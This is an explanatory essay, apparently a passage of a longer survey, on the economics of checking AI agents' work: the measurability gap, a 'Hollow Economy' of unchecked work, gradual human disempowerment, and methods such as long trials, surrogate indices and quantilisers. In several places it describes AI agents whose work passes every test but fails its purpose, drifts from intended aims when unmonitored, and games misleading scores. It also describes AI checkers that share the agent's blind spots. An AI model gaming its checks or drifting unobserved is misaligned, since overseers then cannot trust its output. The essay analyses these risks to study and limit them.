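Here *i* is the difficulty of the task, *K* is computing power, *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake shows up, and *S* is the checker's experience. A coding error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to fail, and whoever approved it is responsible all that time. Computing power can grow very quickly, but people gain experience only through practice.

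A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person. It checks the result if the check costs less than a budget *B*, the most that checking is worth to the firm. In the made-up example below, a person would charge $100 for each task, and *B* is $40.

| Task | Cost with AI now | Cost with ten times the computing power | Cost of a check | Who does it now | Who does it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
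| Entering invoices | $2 | $0.20 | $5 | AI, checked | AI, checked |
| Planning a bridge's upkeep | $20 | $2 | $300 | AI, unchecked | AI, unchecked |
| Fitting deliveries into fewer lorries | $500 | $50 | $10 | A person | AI, checked |
| Setting a ten-year research plan | $500 | $50 | $900 | A person | AI, unchecked |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. In the example, it rises from 2/4 − 2/4 = 0 to 4/4 − 2/4 = 0.5. The gap starts at zero even though AI already plans the bridge's upkeep unchecked, because the lorry task, which people can check but AI can't yet do cheaply, offsets it. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the risk comes from the tasks AI does unchecked. Those tasks rise from one to two, but so do the tasks AI does safely.

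They also expect checks to become more expensive as automation removes the junior jobs in which future checkers gain experience. Whether this happens depends on wages. In one extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so less experienced checkers cost less per check.

### Why firms skip the check

Suppose an AI agent saves a firm $50 on each job. One unchecked job in 100 causes $8,000 of damage, an average of $80 a job, and checking every job, at $30 each, would prevent it. If the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, its expected loss from damage is $20 per unchecked job. It therefore expects to make $30 on an unchecked job and $20 on a checked one, so it skips the check. For society, an unchecked job loses $30 on average and a checked one gains $20. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would check every job.

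Firms have other reasons to check too little. Each firm's checking produces tools and lessons that its rivals can use for free. Buyers may also be unable to tell checked work from unchecked work, particularly if AI can write convincing certificates for both. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) likens this to the hidden-quality problem that the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market. If checked and unchecked work sell at the same price, a firm can't recover the cost of checking.

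### The Hollow Economy and the Augmented Economy

In the model, some unchecked work passes every test but fails its real purpose. Catalini and colleagues call this loss a "Trojan Horse" externality and calculate it as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share that people check, and *τ* is alignment, or how closely the agents' aims match what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 units of work, 60% of it checked, and an alignment of 0.75, *X* is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10.

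The loss then reduces investment. Each year, the capital stock changes by output minus consumption, *X* and wear. If output is 100, consumption 75, *X* 10 and wear 12, capital grows by 3. If people check only 40% of the work, *X* rises to 15, and capital shrinks by 2 even if output stays the same.

Alignment can decay as well. For a constant measurability gap Δ*m*, it settles at

*τ* = *T*/(*T* + *η*Δ*m*),

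where *T* is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI, and *η* is how readily unchecked agents drift from their purpose. If the gap is 0.5 and *η* is 1, alignment settles at 0.17 when people spend 10% of their time on oversight, and at 0.5 when they spend half.

In the Hollow Economy, measured activity booms while alignment and the share of work that people check both fall, until each extra agent takes away more than it adds. Suppose a unit of checked work adds half a unit of output. If people check half the work, an extra agent is worthwhile as long as alignment is above 0.5. If they check only a fifth, alignment has to be above 0.875. In the Augmented Economy, people's ability to check work keeps up with the amount agents do. Both outcomes come from the same equations under different assumptions.

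| Assumption | Hollow Economy | Augmented Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for damage | Mostly outsiders | The firm, through liability or insurance |
| Time before a mistake shows up | Stays long | Falls with better monitoring and records |
| Checkers' experience | Declines | Practice in simulations maintains it |
| How firms make checking cheaper | They let AI check AI despite shared blind spots | They give human checkers better tools |
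| What unchecked agents do | Keep pushing on their targets | Fall back on cautious behaviour |

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities from data, and some of their assumptions are hard to accept. In their equations, unchecked work adds nothing to output, although an unchecked translation is often good. The equations also subtract *X*, an amount of labour, from output one for one, so the break-even points above depend on an arbitrary exchange rate. And because only checked work counts as output, the equations don't show how faulty work could inflate GDP, which the paper says would happen.

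The Flash Crash and Zillow's home-buying business have been cited as small precursors of the Hollow Economy. But Zillow itself bore most of the losses from that business and closed it within a few years. If anything, this shows how quickly a firm corrects a mistake it has to pay for.

### When people lose their economic weight

Even if people could check everything, they could still lose their influence over what the economy produces. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how this could happen gradually. In his account, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as actual safety, and over time people lose the ability to direct society. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), listed people's displacement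 from the economy among the social conditions that could make a disaster more likely.

Critch later imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. In the account of this scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies automate one department at a time, and executives who try to bring back human oversight fall behind faster rivals.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger (2025), extend the economic argument. They note that labour receives about 60% of American GDP and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops reliably sell coffee because people want it and have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because employers need their work. Workers can also strike, and consumers can boycott a company. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence without anyone intending it.

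Kulveit and colleagues see several reasons for firms to keep automating. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, but training a person takes years. Governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes automation more likely.

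They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less economic influence. Suppose total spending rises from 100 to 1,000 and household spending rises from 70 to 100, with prices unchanged. Households can buy 43% more than before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 10%, so firms have less reason to produce what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of energy tripled, households with 43% more money could afford less than half as much energy as before.

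Governments might also become less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a language model processes), compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its revenue from oil wells or data centres depends less on its citizens' work. But the paper also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its people have kept both their income and their political power.

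### Is growth the wrong goal?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the economy is already misaligned with human welfare because it pursues endless growth. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating higher GDP as a goal. In their view, an AI agent that does exactly what a growth-seeking firm wants can still do harm, even if someone checks all of its work.

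As environmental evidence, they cite research finding that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change and water use, while billions of people still lack essentials. They also compared 417 occupations. In 2013 estimates, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. In 2023 estimates, which cover language models, that pattern weakened or reversed. AI might therefore take over work that people value, although exposure to automation doesn't necessarily mean a job will be lost.

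O'Neill and colleagues recommend satisficing, which means reaching "enough" on several goals without pushing any of them to an extreme. In the plant described earlier, which divides 100 units of resources between output and machine condition, software that pursued only output ended with a welfare of 4.60, compared with a maximum of 7.82. Requiring at least 20 units for each goal would keep welfare at 7.38 or higher. However, satisficing still leaves omitted goals unprotected, because they have no threshold.

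They also propose caps on resources, such as the energy or computing power that AI may use. Efficiency alone may not reduce total use. If a data centre halves the electricity it needs per query and people then make three times as many queries, its total use rises by 50%. If its electricity were capped at the old level, queries could only double. A tax on environmental damage is more flexible but doesn't guarantee a particular total. Unlike a Soviet output target, a cap lets people decide how to use the electricity, though someone still has to set the cap.

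The case for caps is stronger than the claim that growth itself is the problem. Firms usually tell software to raise profit or cut costs, and hardly anyone tells it to raise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues have no experiment showing that AI would learn from the economy around it to pursue endless growth. They also say that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, but Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that happiness kept rising with income for most people in their American sample.

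Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI by its effect on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would include safeguards so that a gain in one area couldn't hide a serious loss in another. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework in a field trial.

### Owners, customers and voters

A good reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would still own the machines and could spend dividends as they now spend wages. If pension funds own the AI companies, the profits go to pensioners, who will spend them on things people want. People won't pay for a data centre, even one that serves only other machines, unless they expect to get something from it eventually. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital, government redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous.

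Ownership protects people only to the extent that they have it, and a small minority of households owns most shares. An economy that served only those households would still serve people, but far fewer of them. Owners might also let AI make their decisions, which would weaken their influence even if they kept the income.

Another reply is that firms need paying customers, and there would be too few if every company replaced its workers. This is a serious problem for business as a whole, but it does little to restrain any single company. A carmaker that cuts its wage bill keeps the whole saving, while its former workers' lower spending mostly hurts other firms.

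Sales can also hold up while workers buy less, because spending on new machines is demand too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) analyses when the savings from capital and AI labour are enough to pay for further automation. Suppose output is 100, owners save 40% of their income, and maintaining and extending automation costs 25 a year. If owners receive 40, they save 16, and the other 9 has to come from elsewhere. If they receive 70, they save 28, and automation can continue without any savings from workers.

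Wages might not collapse, however. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but total wages end up at least as high as before. People would then be no poorer, unless the price of essentials such as land rose faster than their pay.

People also have political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Governments could also direct money to people who lose their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation will use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Both arguments are plausible, which is a reason to settle ownership and tax rules while most people still have economic power.

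Liability and taxes can correct many of the losses in the model by Catalini and colleagues, who recommend liability. In the example of the $30 check, full liability was enough to make the firm choose what was best for everyone. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the damage to a particular firm, or when the firm has gone bankrupt by the time the damage appears.

### Will AI make checking cheap too?

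The Hollow Economy depends on checks staying expensive. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes between checks that are hard only because nobody has built the tools and checks that take expert judgement about causes or context. Better tools should solve the first problem, but in the second case a customer may not recognise bad work even after using it.

AI checks are already very cheap for some tasks. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents that received one round of AI review completed 62.7% of test tasks correctly, at a total cost of $0.47 per attempt. A second round raised this to 65.6% and added $0.14, about what eight seconds of a person's time costs at $60 an hour. However, the second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

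Catalini and colleagues' main objection to AI checking is that the checker may share the agent's blind spots. If an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong and a checker misses one mistake in ten, 1% of the jobs go out with mistakes. If the checker misses six in ten because it makes the same errors, 6% do. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system that chooses among ten attempts at the same task for between $1.44 and $3.92, had this problem. When all ten contained the same wrong claim, the AI that was supposed to challenge it sometimes upheld it. Cheap checks therefore weaken the case for a Hollow Economy, but less than their price suggests.

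*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) develops a version of the theory for scientific journals. Researchers know how good their work is, but editors see only how ambitious it looks. When AI makes ambitious-looking papers easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and editors have to use reviewers' limited time to tell them apart. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors use the best possible rules.

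In Achim's model, cheaper research would never reduce verified knowledge if editors could see quality directly. The bottleneck therefore arises because they can't, and cheaper production makes it worse. Better checking technology and submission fees also help. Achim adds that total welfare could rise even if verified knowledge fell, because research would cost less to produce.

### What the early data show

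Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers adopted AI early and record most of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026). If the two increases apply to the same developers, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity.

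A verification bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would a bottleneck in deciding what to build, getting the parts to work together or persuading people to try the product. Developers who use AI may split their work into more and smaller changes, which would inflate the activity figures. Downloads are also a poor measure of value, since software can improve without attracting more users and companies write many programs only for themselves. The results suggest that coding activity is a bad proxy for useful output, but they don't show that the extra code does any harm.

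He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program, had reached 2.09 times its baseline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That share should have risen if unchecked work were quickly filling programs with obvious faults, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the Hollow Economy.

A flat reversal rate can still mean more total damage as the number of changes grows. If developers reverse 2% of changes, they reverse 2 out of 100 and about 4 out of 209. They also reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, whereas Catalini and colleagues worry most about faults that pass every test and surface years later. Programmers can check much of their work automatically, so even a good long-term record in software wouldn't show that unchecked work is safe in medicine or bridge maintenance.

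The evidence from journals is also mixed. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers were accepting about as many as before. The share of invitations accepted had also been falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

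A study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which Achim cites, comes closer to the theory. More sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with it, so polished prose had stopped being a sign of good research. Editors who still relied on it would send reviewers the wrong papers. However, Kusumegi and colleagues could detect this only because journals were still telling good papers from bad ones.

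## How can slow damage be detected and limited?

A harmful policy can pass a trial that ends before the harm appears. The plant that skipped its upkeep stayed ahead for eleven weeks, so that policy could have passed a shorter trial.

Online companies have a lot of experience with this problem because they run thousands of randomised trials a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts said a typical trial lasts three days to three months, although the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year.

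They also agreed that a short-run gain seldom turns into a long-run loss. Netflix reviewed 200 trials and found that in 95% of them it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The exceptions mostly involve pricing, aggressive charging in games and the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after one month but less active after two years. Short trials can also reject good changes. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months.

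This is only partly reassuring for automated management. Two months is short, and companies tend to stop trials with very large effects early, so they rarely learn how those trials would have turned out. The 95% figure also describes changes that people thought worth testing. Software that tries thousands of policies and keeps the one with the best two-week score is more likely to pick one of the exceptions.

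### Google's study of ads blindness

Google measured one of these exceptions in detail. People gradually learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones, which is called ads blindness, and click more after seeing good ones. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) introduced a way to measure this learning, which their blog post *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* also explains.

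Suppose Google shows extra ads to one random group of users for three months and the usual ads to another. The first group may click on a smaller share of ads because the extra ads are worse, or because its members have learned to ignore ads. To separate these causes, the researchers showed both groups the same ads after such a period. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had seen before.

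That method gives no answer until the trial is over, so the researchers added a second group. Each day, they picked new users at random from a large pool that normally saw the usual ads, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. Both groups then saw the same ads on the same day, but one had seen them for weeks and the other had only just started. By comparing the two groups every day, the researchers could watch the habit form. (They tracked browsers through cookies, so a "user" was really a browser.)

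They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly according to

*L*(*t*) = *L*∞ (1 − e^(−*kt*)),

where *L*(*t*) is the learned change after *t* days, *L*∞ is the final change and *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten.

In a made-up example, extra ads raise revenue by 10% at once, but users eventually click on 15% fewer of the ads they see. Half of the remaining drop in clicking happens every 30 days.

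| Day | Learned change in clicks per ad | Revenue compared with the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10.0% |
| 14 | −4.1% | +5.4% |
| 40 | −9.0% | 0% |
| 90 | −13.1% | −4.4% |
| Eventually | −15.0% | −6.5% |

A two-week trial would approve the extra ads, and the company would lose money on them from day 40 onwards.

Google couldn't run a three-month study for every change, so Hohnhold and colleagues built simple models that predicted the learned change in users' behavior from measures available within days. They found that this change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by their relevance and by the pages they led to. Combining the predicted change with the immediate effect on revenue gave Google a long-run score for each new idea. The models were based on only a few long studies and worked poorly for changes to the page's design.

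Google acted on the results. In 2011, it changed the auction that ranks ads to include the long-term effect of showing each one. Internal slides that the US Department of Justice (2023) published as a trial exhibit give the formula as

value = bid × chance of a click − *β*,

where *β* is a "blindness" cost. Suppose one advertiser bids $3 for an ad with a 4% chance of a click, and another bids $1 for an ad with a 10% chance. The first is worth 12 cents and the second 10 cents. If the blindness costs are 5 cents and 1 cent, the second ad wins by 9 cents to 7.

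Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The slides describe another large cut, called Melting Pot. Revenue per search fell sharply at first but recovered after several weeks. Total revenue recovered after several months. People seemed to search about 0.4% more.

These are Google's accounts of its own product, but they are unusually convincing because the company gave up revenue by acting on the results. The long-run score still left out advertisers. Google made the cut by raising the minimum an ad had to be worth to appear, which also raises what advertisers pay. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that trials that randomise users can't measure the effects on advertisers.

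### Holdouts, staggered starts and stress tests

Firms can measure slow effects by keeping a holdout group, which stays under the old policy for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis et al.) uses one at Facebook, where 0.5% of users have seen no ads since 2013. In 2022, those users valued Facebook about as much as users who saw ads did, so a long trial can also show that a feared harm is small or absent.

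A holdout is cheap for a large firm. If a new policy raises revenue by 2% and the firm withholds it from 5% of customers, the holdout costs 0.1% of revenue. Small firms have more trouble because their figures are noisy. The essayist Gwern switched ads on and off across his website in random two-day blocks for over nine months. He estimated that ads cut traffic by about 10%, more than the roughly 3% loss he could accept, but he needed a specially designed statistical model to detect the effect.

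A company with 12 plants could install the control software in three randomly chosen plants each quarter. If output drops in each plant about nine months after its own installation, the software is a likely cause, because a recession would hit all the plants at once. The comparison ends when the last plant gets the software, so it helps to leave one or two without it for longer.

Rare failures are harder to detect. To be fairly sure that a plant's yearly chance of a serious breakdown is below 2%, its owner would need about 150 plant-years without one, such as 30 plants for five years. Stress tests are quicker. The owner can delay a delivery, feed the controller a false temperature or double the orders in a simulator, then measure how long recovery takes. Such tests cover only the failures someone thought of, and a firm that knows the tests in advance may prepare for little else.

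Owners should also track worst cases, but a short record may not include any. Suppose a controller loses £40 on most days and £5,000 on one day in a hundred. A 60-day trial has a 55% chance of containing no bad day, in which case its worst daily loss will match its average. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) reports this problem in simulation, where extreme outcomes were so scarce in the data that the estimated worst cases matched the mean. The researchers smoothed the data to fill the gap, so the result depends partly on the smoothing method.

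Tracking reserves is easier, because they shrink before anything fails. In the plant that skips upkeep, the hours of overdue maintenance rise from the first week. A manager who saw that figure beside weekly output could tell that something was wrong without a long trial.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Google's models belong to a wider family of methods that predict slow outcomes from fast ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into one prediction. If *Y* is the long-run outcome, *S* the short-run results and *X* what was known about each person beforehand, the index is

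E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

the average long-run outcome of past people with the same *S* and *X*. Researchers estimate it from old data, then use it to compare the groups in a new trial.

Suppose a shop's records show that each extra visit in a customer's first month goes with £20 more spending over two years, and each complaint with £30 less. If a new pricing program adds an average of half a visit and a tenth of a complaint per customer, the index predicts that average spending per customer will rise by £10 − £3 = £7 over two years.

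Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in California. The first six quarters of data would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full data.

The method needs a properly randomised trial, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two further conditions. The relationship between short-run and long-run results in the old data must still hold. More importantly, the policy must affect the long-run outcome only through the short-run results in the index. If the shop's program also makes customers feel cheated, and this does not show up in visits or complaints for a year, the index will miss the damage.

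The relationship in the old data may also be misleading. People with plenty of free time visit a website often and keep using it for years, but getting busy people to visit more may not make them stay longer, because they still lack free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such hidden causes can make an index overstate the benefit, and even predict a gain when customers are leaving.

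Optimising the index makes both problems worse. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, people who use an app a week after joining tend to be active after 60 days. A team could raise the first figure by sending every new user a notification on day 7. More people would open the app that day, but they would have no more reason to stay. Software that optimises the index will find such tricks faster than a team, and each one breaks the assumption that made the index useful.

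Even so, an index can be better than a plain short-run target. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing by the first six months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, whereas the index's estimates of the effect soon became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the paper had too little data to detect small differences between policies.

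The workshop's experts preferred simple indices based on past trials. These can also mislead, because a trial group that happens to contain keen customers will score well on both early visits and later spending. A firm can avoid this error by randomly splitting each trial in two and comparing visits in one half with spending in the other. It also has to keep some long trials running, because an index may stop working once the software begins to optimise it.

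### Limits and penalties

Detection comes too late if the damage is permanent. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. Ordinary business software can use simpler limits, such as the spending caps on ordering agents and the fallback controllers described earlier.

If *R* is profit and *C* is harm, a designer can tell the software to maximise

*R* − *λC*, or *R* subject to *C* ≤ *c*.

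A designer can put a price *λ* on harm or set a limit *c* on it. Suppose running a furnace too hot for an hour damages its lining, and the designer sets a penalty of £30 for each such hour. If the extra output from that hour is worth £20, the controller keeps the furnace cool. If the output price doubles, the extra output is worth £40, and the controller runs the furnace hot all day. A limit would hold at any output price, but it would also prevent a hot hour that was worth far more than the lining.

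A penalty therefore suits harm that adds up gradually and can be priced, such as fuel use. A limit suits harm that becomes disastrous beyond some point. The limit should be a level the owner would be happy to see every day, because the software will probably operate right at it. In the simulations in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller kept the probability of failure close to the permitted value. The researchers counted this as an advantage because taking all the permitted risk earned a higher return.

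Designers can also make the measure of harm more cautious. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a controller that measures harm as the average of the worst outcomes. The designer chooses what share of outcomes counts as the worst.

Using several metrics makes it harder to improve the score at the expense of everything else. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) also suggests keeping some metrics secret, picking them at random or choosing them after the work is done, and considering, before adopting a metric, how people might game it. For example, a warehouse could count parcels and also check a random sample for damage. But more metrics cost more to collect, and Manheim warns that secrecy can make a system seem unfair, and it would be hard to defend firing someone over a standard they had never seen.

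### Planning for error

Robust optimisation is a way to choose a plan that still works if some estimates are wrong. Suppose a workshop has 1,000 machine-hours a week, and each job takes 10 hours on average but may take up to 2 hours more or less. A plan with 100 jobs will overrun about half the time, because it fits only if the jobs average 10 hours or less. If the workshop assumes that every job takes 12 hours, it can accept only 83 jobs.

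In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed protecting against only a chosen number of bad surprises, Γ. With *n* jobs, the workshop then needs

10*n* + 2Γ ≤ 1,000.

If Γ is 24, it can accept 95 jobs. When errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of running out of time is at most about

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√*n*) ≈ 1%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The workshop gives up 5 jobs instead of 17 for nearly the same protection. But if a bad batch of steel slows every job at once, the errors aren't independent and the 1% figure no longer applies.

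Satisficing, described earlier, removes the reason to keep improving a plan once it is good enough, but it doesn't determine which acceptable plan to choose. Software that needs to make at least £1 million could still pick an extreme plan that makes £2 million by neglecting the machines.

Quantilisers deal with this by choosing at random from the better-scoring part of what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed at the institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Let *D*(*a*) be how often managers ordinarily take action *a*, and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. A quantiliser that chooses from the best-scoring share *q* of those actions takes each one with a probability *Q*(*a*) of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Its expected harm therefore satisfies

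Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

A quantiliser that picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary actions has an expected harm of at most ten times the average for those ordinary actions. Suppose 10 of a manager's last 100 decisions each did 1 unit of harm, an average of 0.1. In the worst case, those 10 also scored highest, so the quantiliser always picks a harmful one and its expected harm is 1. If harm is unrelated to score, the expected harm stays at 0.1. A maximiser has no such bound, because it may choose something no manager has ever done.

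The bound gives much less protection against slow damage. Suppose managers skip upkeep in one week out of ten, and those weeks have the highest output. A quantiliser that chooses afresh each week from the best tenth will skip upkeep every week. If managers skipped upkeep at random, the chance of their skipping it 12 weeks in a row would be about one in a trillion. A firm could avoid the problem by having the quantiliser choose among plans for a whole year, but few firms have enough yearly plans on record.

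*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on which effects the score omits. If those effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, they may cancel out in the average of ordinary actions, while the best-scoring tenth could contain mostly actions with bad effects. In that case, only copying people has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores, and they did better than a maximiser in all three. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. But only the strictest quantiliser in that task clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. These were small games, so the results are weak evidence of how a quantiliser would run a warehouse.

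### Who pays for caution?

Each of these methods gives up something that a competitor might keep.

| Method | Main cost | Who bears it | Why a competing firm may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | Delayed gains for some customers | The firm and those customers | Rivals launch everywhere at once |
| Hard limit | Lost output when crossing it would be worthwhile | The owner, and customers who wait | Rivals can promise more |
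| Weighted penalty | Research to set the price of harm | The owner, or outsiders if the price is too low | Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce its profit |
| Several metrics | Data collection and disputes over weights | The owner and the staff who record the data | One headline figure is easier to sell to investors |
| Robust optimisation | Lower average output | The owner, or customers through prices | Rivals are cheaper until something goes wrong |
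| Satisficing | Profit above the threshold | Shareholders | Investors compare profits |
| Quantiliser | The best plans, and a record of ordinary ones | The owner | A maximiser earns more in a normal year |

A firm can adopt any of these measures alone if the slow damage would eventually reduce its own profit. Google had a reason to show fewer ads because it would otherwise have lost future clicks itself. It could also afford several months of lower revenue, which a firm short of cash might not survive. Managers who expect to leave within a year may refuse to adopt them, even if the owners would gain.

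When the damage falls on someone else, liability can give the firm a reason to prevent it, as in the earlier example of the $30 check. A law could also require insurance in case the firm can't pay, and an insurer would want to see the maintenance records and stress tests before setting a price.

Some precautions work only if other firms take them too. A solar plant that stays connected through a brief voltage spike risks its own equipment, and the grid gains little if neighbouring plants disconnect. A common standard can set the same rule for all of them. Standards also help buyers compare how well suppliers maintain their equipment. Without them, a haulier that spends 4% more on upkeep may lose contracts to a cheaper rival long before the rival's lorries break down. An industry can write its own standards, but its largest members may choose rules that suit them, and firms can ignore voluntary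 standards.

Regulation is needed when the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue, or when no single firm can see it. Market-wide circuit breakers are an example, because one broker can't stop a crash by halting its own trading. But a regulator can make mistakes on a larger scale than a firm, since a uniform risk limit may make every bank sell at once. The cost of complying usually burdens small firms most.

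Regulators could also use long trials. Suppose a city wanted to know whether shared pricing software raises rents. Withholding the software from a few flats in every building would show little, because their rents would still follow those of the flats around them. The city would have to switch the software off in whole neighbourhoods chosen at random, a trial that landlords who profit from the software have no reason to run.
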